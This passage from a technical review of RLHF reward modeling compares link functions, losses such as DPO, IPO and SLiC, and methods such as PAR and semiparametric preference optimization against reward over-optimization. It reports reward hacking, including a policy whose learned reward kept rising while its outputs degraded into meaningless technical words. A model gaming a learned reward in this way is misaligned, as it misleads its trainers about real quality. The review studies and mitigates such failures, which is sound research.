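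Kwa and colleagues had described a similar problem in a footnote. In their example, utility has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. As one selects for ever higher reward, utility tends to 1, not 0 as they state, because the best responses within the noisy range still have an advantage. Their point still holds, since utility stays bounded even though the error is light-tailed at every utility level.

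Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied the version with only correct and wrong answers. If both groups have normally distributed scores, best-of-N improves at first and then deteriorates when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

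N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, it takes about 270,000, so a reward model could have this flaw without anyone noticing.

Yano and colleagues looked for the pattern in real scores. They used six reward models and 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and code, with 10,000 responses per pair. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89 percent of cases, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. This is better evidence about error than the earlier tail measurements because the researchers knew which answers were correct. It also shows that real errors can depend on quality, contrary to the independence assumption.

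### How often selection fails on real responses

Gui and colleagues also examined public data with 32 responses per prompt, scored by 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a benchmark of Python programming problems.

In one of those six, with Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Selecting with Starling-7B lowered accuracy even at N = 2, and the loss reached 16.5 points by N = 32. Starling-7B's scores on chat text had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, so light-tailed scores on one kind of text offer little protection against over-optimization on another.

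These failures may have little to do with tails. The six reward models ranked pairs of correct and wrong programs with 39 to 54 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. Rank accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on N almost as well as the quality of the top-scoring responses did. The spread of the top scores, without information about correctness, predicted this worse than chance.

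In a controlled experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy as they chose from more answers. The only clear decline occurred when the Tulu-3 8B reward model saw only the answers. Its accuracy peaked when it chose from N = 4 answers and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256 (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8).

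Removing the question doesn't fully explain the result, because the failing condition also presented the answer as if the user had written it. When the researchers restored the normal chat format and replaced the question with a placeholder, the decline shrank to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically supported. An unfamiliar input format can therefore damage the top of a ranking, but developers would rarely use a reward model this way.

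### Adjusting selection to the tail of the scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes estimating how heavy the reward tail is for each prompt and selecting responses more cautiously when it is heavy. The paper uses "heavy tail" differently from Kwa's theorem. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense, and it calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum.

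For each prompt, the method samples N responses and estimates how heavy the reward tail is from how the top √N scores approach the maximum. It then chooses a penalty that lies between the KL penalty, which makes a response's chance of selection grow exponentially with its reward, and the chi-squared penalty, which makes it grow only linearly. The heavier the estimated tail, the closer the chosen penalty is to chi-squared.

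Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive method on two mathematics benchmarks, a multiple-choice benchmark and a simulated preference task, with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. True quality typically fell at large N under ordinary and soft best-of-N. The linear rule avoided this decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher peak than the linear rule without the later decline. The estimated tails varied widely between prompts, which supports adjusting the rule for each one.

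The method still uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish a cluster of high scores with many good responses from one with many overrated responses. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. Unlike best-of-N, the method is sensitive to the choice of link. If a new link squared every response's distance from the maximum reward, the ranking would stay the same but the estimated tail index would double.

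### From the link's tail to the reward's tail

The tail of the link function can affect the tail of the rewards. For example, suppose a reward model computes each response's reward by applying the inverse link to its exact win rate against a fixed opponent. Suppose also that win rates for the reference policy's responses are spread evenly near 1, so that 1 percent of responses win more than 99 percent of the time and 0.1 percent win more than 99.9 percent of the time.

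A response has a reward above u exactly when its win rate is above g(u), where g is the link function. If win rates are evenly spread, the share of such responses is 1 − g(u), the upper tail of the link. The rewards therefore have a normal tail under the probit link, an exponential tail under the logistic link and a Cauchy tail under the Cauchit link.

KL-penalized training has an optimal policy only if the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy is finite. The next table gives this average for win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, with each link in its standard units.

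| Link | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 1.13 | 1.65 | 7.4 | 5 × 10^21 |
| Logistic | 1.57 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Cauchit | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The average is finite for the probit link at every β, for the logistic link only if β is above 1, and for the Cauchit link never. When it is infinite, the policy can always gain more reward than it loses to the penalty. With an exponential tail, for example, gaining 10 points of reward adds about 10 nats of KL divergence, so the gain exceeds the penalty at any scale if β is below 1.

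The threshold for the logistic link depends on the assumed win rates. It would drop from 1 to 0.5 if very high win rates were rarer, with their share falling as the square of the upset rate, so that only 0.01 percent of responses won more than 99 percent of the time. The Cauchit average would still be infinite, because a power of a Cauchy tail is still heavy.

Real networks may behave quite differently. A language model can produce only finitely many texts of limited length, and many networks normalize the last hidden state, so their rewards are bounded and the average is finite. Training on single labels for a limited time also keeps most reward gaps far below the values that extreme win rates would imply. The calculation predicts an exponential tail for the logistic loss, which most reward models use, but Li and colleagues found a normal tail in their examples. The link is therefore at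 most one of several influences on the reward tail.

Even where the calculation holds, it produces very high rewards for very good responses, not errors independent of quality. The ranking is perfect, so best-of-N selects the best of the sampled responses. Yano and colleagues make the more general point that heavy-tailed scores do no harm if correct answers dominate the extreme tail.

KL-penalized training could still fail, because the low-KL construction doesn't require independent errors. If rewards come from a sufficiently heavy-tailed link, a policy could raise its average reward enormously by producing a superb response once in 100,000 outputs and leaving the rest almost unchanged. Its average win rate would rise by at most 0.001 percentage points.

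The Cauchit link adds another risk because, as seen earlier, it magnifies small errors in high win rates. If the network predicted a 99.9 percent win rate for a poor response unlike any in its training data, the link would turn that mistake into a very large reward error unrelated to quality, the kind that makes optimization fail.

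## Experiments that change the link or the loss

No published experiment appears to have trained language-model reward models that differ only in their link (logistic, probit, Student-t or Cauchit) and then optimized a policy against each one. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who replaced the logistic loss with another loss, mostly in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

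### The preferences each loss implies

As noted earlier, the hinge and squared losses don't come from a link. If a loss came from a link g, it would equal −log g(u), so exp(−loss) would equal g(u), and its values at u and −u would add up to one. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), they add up to about 1.14 at u = 1. For the squared loss, (u − 1)², exp(−loss) falls once u passes 1, but a link has to be an increasing function.

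These losses still turn a preference rate into a reward gap. If judges prefer one response to another at a rate p, and the model can give the pair any gap, then the gap with the lowest average loss is a function of p. This function acts as an inverse link. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) gives it as log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss and 2p − 1 for the squared loss. The same calculation applies to the other losses that Tang and colleagues tested.

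| Loss | Gap fitted to a rate p above 50% | At 75% | At 99% | If every label agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 4.60 | Grows without limit |
| Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1.10 | 4.60 | Grows without limit |
| Exponential | half of log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.55 | 2.30 | Grows without limit |
| Squared (IPO) | 2p − 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Truncated squared | 2p − 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Any gap of 1 or more |
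| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any gap of 1 or more |

The exponential and Savage losses imply the same curve as the logistic loss, apart from a change of unit for the exponential, but they weight errors differently. Both squared losses imply a linear link, p = (1 + u)/2, which reaches certainty at a gap of 1. The hinge loss identifies only which response wins more often.

The six losses therefore cover only three shapes, and none has a tail heavier than the logistic's. Experiments with them can show what happens when reward gaps stop growing, but not what a Cauchit link would do.

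### Six losses with similar peaks

In these direct methods, the gap u is β × ρ, where ρ measures how far training has moved the log odds of the winner over the loser from the reference policy. Tang and colleagues expand each loss f around ρ = 0. The first-order term rewards moving toward the winner, and the second-order term penalizes moving far in either direction. Near the reference policy, every smooth loss therefore behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by

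f″(0) / |f′(0)|.

For a loss derived from a link g, this ratio equals 2g′(0), twice the link's slope at zero. If units are scaled so that a 75 percent preference rate corresponds to a gap of 1, the ratio is 0.55 for the logistic link, 0.54 for the probit and 0.64 for the Cauchit. While the policy stays close to the reference, switching between these links is about the same as changing β by less than 20 percent. The link's tail matters only once the policy has moved further.

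Far from the reference policy, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep pushing ρ upward with diminishing force, while the hinge and truncated squared losses stop pushing and the squared loss pushes ρ back down. Tang and colleagues conclude that the tail of a loss determines how strongly it regularizes the policy at a given β. They repeated the three-response example that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had used against DPO. At β = 1, policies trained with the logistic, exponential and Savage losses still converged to always giving the top response, while those trained with the other three stayed closer to the reference policy.

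They then tested all six losses on summarization, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the gold model. It relabeled the training pairs, and they trained policies with each loss at a range of β values for 20,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, the gold model compared the policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed opponent.

For every loss, the gold win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences, but they occurred at a β of about 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and about 10 for the others. At large β, the two squared losses also kept the policy closest to the reference, followed by the hinge loss and then the others.

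The tail of the loss explains this difference better than the expansion around zero does. The expansion predicts the same regularization for the squared and exponential losses, because f″(0)/|f′(0)| is 1 for both, but their best β values were about ten times apart.

A second test used the original human labels, and a prompted PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries. Nearly every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and the peaks were again similar. In direct comparisons at β = 0.1, the policies performed about equally well. The tenfold difference in the best β did not clearly reappear, so it isn't a reliable way to convert β from one loss to another.

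These results are the strongest evidence for the view that the loss matters little once β is tuned, but they can't rule out small effects. Each gold win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the rate is near 50 percent. Tang and colleagues note that a slight advantage for the exponential loss might not be statistically significant.

The experiments also show that an offline loss controls KL divergence only loosely. The second-order penalty applies to responses in the data set, while KL divergence depends on the responses the current policy produces. The two measures moved together when β was large, but much less when it was small. Where they moved together, KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. A loss that limits gaps on the labeled pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close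 to the reference elsewhere.

### Over-optimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares three of these losses on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set on 256 held-out prompts.

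Training with all three losses led to over-optimization. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and runs with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Under the same settings, the 1B model reached much higher KL divergences than the 6.9B model and deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9B model was more resistant.

DPO and SLiC performed similarly. At the same β, IPO ended with lower KL divergence and was less prone to over-optimization. At 6.9B parameters, it showed little or no over-optimization. This is the clearest published sign that a squared loss can reduce over-optimization.

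However, the comparison at equal β favors IPO because β means something different for each loss. IPO has a fixed target for the log odds and DPO doesn't, so the IPO policy may have stopped moving away from the reference policy before quality declined. A fairer test would compare win rates at equal KL divergence. The paper plots win rate against KL divergence for each loss but doesn't give the numerical differences. Tang and colleagues found similar peaks at similar divergences, which suggests that much of IPO's advantage comes from staying closer to the reference policy.

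More surprisingly, SLiC over-optimized about as much as DPO, even though its hinge loss also stops widening a gap once the gap reaches its target. Limiting the effect of each pair in this way is apparently not enough to prevent over-optimization. One difference is that only the squared loss narrows a gap that other pairs have driven past the target.

#### Fit to the labels and probability elsewhere

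The same study found that a better fit to the preference data did not mean a better policy. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no correlation with the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss predicted win rate no better. If this also holds for separate reward models, developers can't choose a link just by checking which one predicts held-out comparisons best.

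Part of the reason is that, as noted earlier, these losses control only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, and changing the link or bounding the loss cannot fix this. For example, if one label favors A over B and another favors B over A, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, even if nearly all the probability goes to a third response.

The researchers looked for this effect in a small artificial task with 27 possible sequences of actions. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on three sequences and then trained it on a single preference, with β set to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in neither stage, and the sequences in the preference pair often lost probability. DPO's results varied widely between runs. A single preference is extremely little data, but the test shows that IPO's bounded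 target doesn't keep probability on the responses that were judged.

Constraining the policy didn't solve the problem of length either. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence for the 2.8B model but did not prevent over-optimization. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on length as a predictor of reward. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features.

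### Loss curvature and training that collapses

Agarwal and colleagues offer a theory of why the squared loss might do better. It depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises around its minimum. If the curve is nearly flat, a policy can have almost the lowest possible loss and still be far from the best policy. They compare the trained policy π with a benchmark π*, the policy whose gaps minimize the expected loss for every pair. In the form given by Agarwal and colleagues, the bound is

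average KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) × Cε/c.

Here ε is the policy's loss minus the benchmark's, c is the curvature, and R bounds the size of the gaps in log odds. C is larger when the data cover the benchmark's responses poorly. The proof uses curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small error in the gaps on the labeled responses, then uses coverage to bound the error on responses the benchmark would produce.

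The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens exponentially as gaps grow. The bound for the logistic loss therefore gets worse when the policy has moved far.

The benchmark depends on the loss, which limits what can be concluded from the bound. For the logistic loss with Bradley-Terry preferences, the benchmark is the usual optimum of KL-penalized training, while for the squared loss it is a policy built on the linear inverse link. Greater curvature brings a policy closer to its own benchmark, but that benchmark could be worse. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the linear preference model is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

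#### What curvature implies for other links

The same argument can be used to compare links directly. For a pair with preference rate p, the curvature of the expected loss at its minimum is g′(u)² / (p(1 − p)), where u is the gap that the link assigns to p. The next table gives calculated values of this curvature, with units matched at a preference rate of 75 percent.

| Preference rate | Logistic | Probit | Cauchit |
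|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.226 | 0.245 | 0.135 |
| 90% | 0.109 | 0.156 | 0.010 |
| 99% | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.00001 |

The heavy-tailed link is the worst choice by this measure. At a 99 percent preference rate, the Cauchit's curvature is about 1,200 times smaller than the logistic's, because a large change in the gap barely changes the predicted rate. A heavy tail limits how much one wrong label on a lopsided pair can distort the reward, but it also leaves that pair's gap poorly determined. No experiment has measured which effect matters more for an optimized language model.

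#### The summarization experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the logistic and squared losses on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They ran each loss with two baselines for the log odds, the reference policy (which gives DPO and IPO) and a uniform policy. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and trained for 20,000 steps with 32 comparisons per step. They then prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the resulting summaries with the initial policy's.

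Results improved at a similar rate early on with both losses and peaked at around 2,000 steps. The logistic versions then collapsed, while the squared versions largely held their peak. With the squared loss, the reference-policy baseline was consistently a little better than the uniform one.

With the reference-policy baseline, the log odds between preferred and rejected responses had moved by an average of 73.2 under the logistic loss by the end of training, which multiplies the odds by about 10^32. Under the squared loss, they had moved by an average of 4.7, which multiplies the odds by about 108. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply under the logistic loss, but the rejected ones fell faster, so the training loss kept improving as the summaries got worse.

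The paper estimates the curvature at those gaps as 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss. These figures are for β times the log odds. For the log odds themselves, which the theorem uses, they would be about 0.0000066 and 0.5, an even larger ratio. The theorem correctly predicts which loss is more fragile, but its bound is far too loose to predict when or how badly training will fail. With R = 73.2, the factor e^R/2 is about 3 × 10^31, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for the logistic policy.

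Training time helps reconcile this result with that of Tang and colleagues. They pooled checkpoints from throughout training and compared the best ones, so a later collapse barely affected their comparison. Agarwal and colleagues followed one setting over time with a learning rate of 0.0001, several times higher than the two rates in the gold-model test. If their data set was about as large as the 92,000 pairs in the Pythia study, performance with the logistic loss peaked within the first pass and training continued for about seven. Together, the studies suggest the logistic loss can reach a similar peak, but performance falls more when training runs too long.

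Two details of the setup may have affected the size of the difference. The best β for the logistic loss was 0.1, the lowest value tested, so a lower value might have worked better. The judge was instructed to favor very short summaries, so a policy that became wordier would lose for that reason as well.

### Bradley-Terry reward models against plain classifiers

The largest of these comparisons, in Sun, Shen and Ton's (2025) *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, does train separate reward models and reports more than 12,000 runs. The paper is the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, which supplied both the earlier error bound that worsens as preferences approach certainty and the argument that a reward model only needs to get the order right.

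The theory behind that bound makes near-certain preferences costly in another way too. It assumes a limit on how often such pairs occur, described by a constant α that is larger when they are rarer. The main factor in the bound on errors in the predicted rates shrinks with the number of comparisons n as

n^(−(1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d)),

where s measures how smooth the true reward is and d is the dimension of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a response. Rarer near-certain pairs mean faster learning, but the dimension dominates. With s = 2, α = 1 and d = 2,048, a hundred times more data shrinks this factor by less than 1 percent, while the bound's logarithmic factors grow. The theorem shows that learning eventually succeeds, but it doesn't explain why it works with practical amounts of data.

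#### What the classifier learns

If only the order of the rewards matters, the model doesn't need a link. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two separate examples, a winner and a loser, and training an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The classifier's log odds serve as the reward.

With enough data, those log odds reflect how often a response beats the opponents it was paired with. If the opponents are drawn uniformly, ranking responses by their log odds gives the same order as the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the logistic fit also gives this order. Differences between the two methods must then come from limited or uneven data.

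The classifier can misrank responses when their opponents differ in strength. Suppose one response wins 60 percent of its comparisons against opponents whose reward is 2, and another wins 80 percent against opponents whose reward is 0. A classifier that treats the examples separately scores the second response higher. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for the opponents and gives the first response a reward of 2.4 and the second 1.4.

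#### Results under different amounts of noise

Sun and colleagues used three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without fine-tuning, and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models served as gold models. To imitate human error, they drew each label at random, with probabilities given by a logistic function of the gold reward gap. They varied the function's steepness so that the share of wrong labels ranged from 5 to 38 percent. They compared a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier using the same kind of network, and a classifier built from boosted decision trees, scoring each by how much best-of-500 selection improved the gold reward.

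The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, which was ahead only when fewer than about 10 percent of labels were wrong. They also lost less quality as the labels became noisier. With the steepness held at its middle setting, the classifiers led at every data size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The labels came from a logistic function, so the Bradley-Terry model had exactly the right link at every noise level, but another method still outperformed it when noise was high. With limited data, how a method handles errors can matter more than whether its link is correct.

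The experiment doesn't show how the link's tails affect the results. None of the three reward models used a probit or heavy-tailed link, and best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, not their size. Scores are reported only for N = 500, at a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats, so they don't show whether quality had already begun to fall.

#### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

Sun and colleagues also varied which responses the gold model compared. For each prompt they generated ten responses and paired either the two in the middle of the ranking or the best with the worst. With the middle pairs, training often produced reward models that barely improved the gold reward. Pairing responses to different prompts helped a lot when the original pairs came from the middle, but much less when they were the best and worst.

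This finding conflicts with the paper's advice to compare responses close in reward. Close pairs help in estimating the size of a reward gap, but a single label on one is little more accurate than a coin toss. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* calculates that only 67.5 percent of labels are correct if rewards are normally distributed and their standard deviation times the steepness of the judge's logistic curve is 1. Making the responses more varied in reward raises that share as effectively as finding a more careful judge.

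Lopsided pairs are therefore useful for learning which features people like, but the links disagree most on these pairs. A data set built from clear wins may produce a good ranking but make the size of the rewards depend more on the assumed link.

### A logistic model of linear preferences

In 2025, Zhang and Ying directly tested the effect of assuming the wrong link. The true link was linear, and their method, Sign-SZPO, did better than methods that assumed a logistic link. Sign-SZPO uses only the sign of an estimated difference in value. The response with the higher reward in any pair is the same under every increasing link, so the method doesn't require a known link, but it treats a narrow advantage the same as an overwhelming one.

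A calculation shows how this mismatch distorts rewards. If rewards are scaled so that a 75 percent preference rate means a gap of 1, rates of 95 and 99 percent mean gaps of 1.80 and 1.96 under the linear link, but 2.68 and 4.18 under the logistic link. KL-penalized training with β = 1 should favor a response with a 99 percent win rate over one with 95 percent by a factor of 1.17, but the logistic rewards give a factor of 4.5.

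Predictions for unseen pairs would be wrong as well. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, the linear link predicts that A always beats C, while the logistic link predicts that A wins 90 percent of the time. If the data follow the linear link and include all three comparisons, logistic rewards cannot fit all three win rates exactly, however many labels there are.

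The squared loss would suit these preferences because it recovers the linear gaps. But a linear link is an unusual alternative to the logistic, and it allows no errors once the gap is large enough. Human judges make mistakes even on obvious comparisons, so a heavy-tailed link or a lapse rate would be a more realistic test. Either would distort the logistic rewards in the opposite direction.

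## Methods that bound the reward, estimate the link or collect preference strength

Developers rarely know which link function describes their judges' choices. They can limit how extreme the rewards or predicted preferences become, so that the link's tail matters less. They can also estimate the link from the comparisons, or collect data on how strong each preference is, which provides some of the information about magnitude that would otherwise come from the assumed link.

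### Turning rewards back into win probabilities

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model unchanged and transform its scores before training the policy on them. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M responses to the same prompt from the reference policy and computes

training reward = average over m of 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_m))),

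where r is the reward of the policy's response and r_m is the reward of the m-th sampled response.

This step undoes the inverse link. A logistic reward model turns a 99 percent preference rate into a reward gap of 4.6, and the logistic function turns that gap back into 0.99. A probit or Cauchit reward model would also give 0.99 with the matching link. If the reward model is accurate, the training reward is the average win rate against the reference policy. IPO maximizes the same quantity when its comparison responses come from that policy.

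Under PAR, the assumed link still affects pairs that no judge compared, but less strongly. In the earlier example with four responses, A beat X 99 percent of the time, while B's lead over X was inferred by chaining two 90 percent win rates. With X as the only sampled response, A earns 0.99 under every link, and B earns 0.988 under the logistic link, 0.995 under the probit and 0.949 under the Cauchit. The probit still ranks B above A, and the other two links still rank A above B, but the gap between A and B under the Cauchit shrinks from 25.6 points to 0.04. PAR keeps the order of the rewards, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

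The training reward rises more slowly as the gap grows. Against a single sampled response, raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 0.23, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011. However, Fu and colleagues use a KL weight of just 0.005. At the optimum of KL-penalized training with that weight, the probability ratio between a response with a training reward of 0.999 and one with 0.99 would be 6 times what it is under the reference policy. With the raw logistic rewards, that factor would be about 10^200. Even with the bounded reward, the factor between responses with 0.99 and 0.75 would be about 10^21. The bound removes most of the incentive at the top of the scale, but it doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy.

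#### Comparison with other transformations

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on the UltraFeedback data set with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic unstable, which then makes the policy updates too aggressive. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one pass through the data, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

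| Reward used to train the policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Raw reward, standardized by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Raw reward, clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0% |
| Logarithm of the logistic function, centered on a high reference reward | 47.6% |
| Raw reward from a model that averages the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
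| Raw reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 by its running minimum and maximum (Minmax) | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

When the policy was trained on the raw learned reward, the reward kept rising while the policy's answers became useless. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy produced a meaningless stream of technical words. Clipping the reward failed just as badly, perhaps because the clipping limits rise with the average reward. The logarithmic version levels off at high rewards but has no lower limit.

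The lead over Minmax is only about 4 points, so this table is weak evidence that the logistic shape itself matters. A second pass through the data gives better evidence, because win rates fell with Minmax and WARM but stayed high with PAR. Sampling one reference response worked about as well as sampling ten, but leaving out the subtraction made the results much worse.

The theory adds little to these results. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. They use γ = 0.999, so the bound is one million. The PAR reward lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 0.25 anyway.

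They also checked whether the reward model's predicted win rates matched the judge's. The two agreed at first but diverged once the prediction passed about 0.8, where the slope of the logistic function is still 64 percent of its maximum. PAR therefore keeps rewarding the policy quite strongly for moving into the range where predictions are unreliable, which may be why it delays over-optimization instead of preventing it.

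Results on other models were mixed. With PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed with raw rewards but Qwen3-4B did not, and all three were stable with PAR. With GRPO, PAR helped less. Llama's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards and ended near 0.62 with PAR, while DPO reached 0.74. For Qwen, raw rewards did slightly better than PAR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training before quality declines.

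GRPO's normalization may explain part of the difference, because it undoes some of the flattening. Suppose four responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above a single reference response. Their PAR rewards differ by less than 0.01, but after GRPO divides by their standard deviation, their advantages range from −1.64 to 0.91.

PAR is cheap to add. It needs no new labels or reward model, only one or more extra responses per prompt.

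### A prior that keeps predictions away from certainty

PAR limits the reward after the reward model has been trained, while *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* changes how the reward model learns. Its method, variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM), treats the preference rate for each pair of responses as uncertain. The network gives each response a utility and a confidence score, which together determine a Beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) for the pair's preference rate. Its mean is the logistic function of the utility gap, and the confidence scores determine its width.

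The loss rewards the network for assigning a high rate to the preferred response. It also adds λ times the KL divergence between the Beta distribution and a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. If the network can choose its outputs freely for each pair, the loss has a single minimum, where the predicted rate is

(1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ).

This predicted rate is the share of wins after one imaginary win, one imaginary loss and 1/λ actual wins. Under the logistic link, it implies a reward gap of log(1 + 1/λ). With λ = 1, one label produces a predicted rate of 67 percent and a gap of 0.69. With λ = 0.1, the rate is 92 percent and the gap is 2.40.

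Keeping the predicted rate below certainty also reduces the disagreement between links. If a 75 percent rate corresponds to a reward gap of 1, a 99 percent rate implies a gap of 3.4 under the probit and 31.8 under the Cauchit, while a 92 percent rate implies gaps of 2.1 and 3.7. But λ now determines how strong a preference one label implies, and the judge's answer provides no information about what λ should be. The theorem also covers only pairs in the training data, so an unfamiliar response could still receive an extreme reward.

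ICRM takes a few example comparisons as input alongside each response, so developers can change its preferences without retraining it. To test this, the researchers reversed a fraction of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference at the same rate. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.26 for a Bradley-Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for ICRM without the prior and 0.14 with it. Weakening the prior as the number of examples grew reduced the mismatch to 0.10. The prior therefore accounts for the improvement. However, the test measures how well the model follows its examples, not how often human judges disagree.

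The researchers also used ICRM to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model scored 53.8 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 51.4 percent when trained with a Bradley-Terry reward model and 50.4 percent when trained with a program that checked the final answer. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The two reward models were also built on different base models, and the ICRM reward, utility multiplied by confidence, had no upper bound. The result is promising for ICRM as a source of reward, but it provides little evidence about whether the prior reduces over-optimization.

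### Learning the link along with the policy

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, learns the link together with the policy instead of assuming a particular one. For KL-penalized training, the method starts from DPO's formula for the reward of a response y, which is β × h(y) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The term h(y) is the log of the ratio of the optimal policy's probability of y to the reference policy's. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the probability that y₁ beats y₀ is g(β × t), where g is the link and t = h(y₁) − h(y₀). Statisticians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the label only through the single number t. DPO fixes g as the logistic function, while Kallus allows any function that increases from 0 to 1.

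#### What the data can identify

As with ordinary rewards, the data can't determine the unit of t. Kallus therefore fixes the KL divergence allowed for the final policy. After training, a search finds the scale at which the policy reaches exactly that divergence, so the original unit no longer matters.

Curved distortions of the index are a more serious problem, because they would change the ratios between gaps. Comparisons among three responses rule them out, since the gaps must add up. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 75 percent of the time each. If that rate means a gap of 1, the gap between A and C is 2, and the link's value at 2 is the rate at which A beats C. This rate is 90.0 percent under the logistic link, 91.1 under the probit and 85.2 under the Cauchit, but the estimator can estimate it from the data without assuming any of these links.

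Kallus proves that the index is identified up to its unit if the comparisons include enough of these triangles, covering the full range of gaps. A single triangle doesn't need many repeated judgments, because the model pools information across prompts. The condition fails for groups of responses that judges never compare with each other.

#### Estimators, guarantees and tests

Kallus proposes three estimators:

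- **Profiling** sorts the comparisons by their current index, fits the increasing curve that best matches the labels, and updates the policy with that curve as the link. It then repeats these steps.
- **Orthogonalizing** predicts each label from other comparisons with a similar index. Its name refers to a property that makes small errors in the estimated link affect the policy only slightly.
- **Ranking** requires no estimate of the link. It compares pairs of comparisons and favors policies whose indices separate wins from losses. The practical version uses a logistic loss on the sum of two winning margins.

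All three methods are proven to converge to the optimal policy, but rates are known only for the last two. For one complex class of policies, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) for orthogonalizing and n^(−1/12) for ranking, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound would take 16 times as much data with orthogonalizing and about 4,100 times as much with ranking. The proofs assume exact optimization, a policy class that contains the optimal policy, bounded indices and one link for all judges and prompts. The rates also require the link's slope to stay above a positive minimum, which is hard to satisfy at large gaps because every link is nearly flat there.

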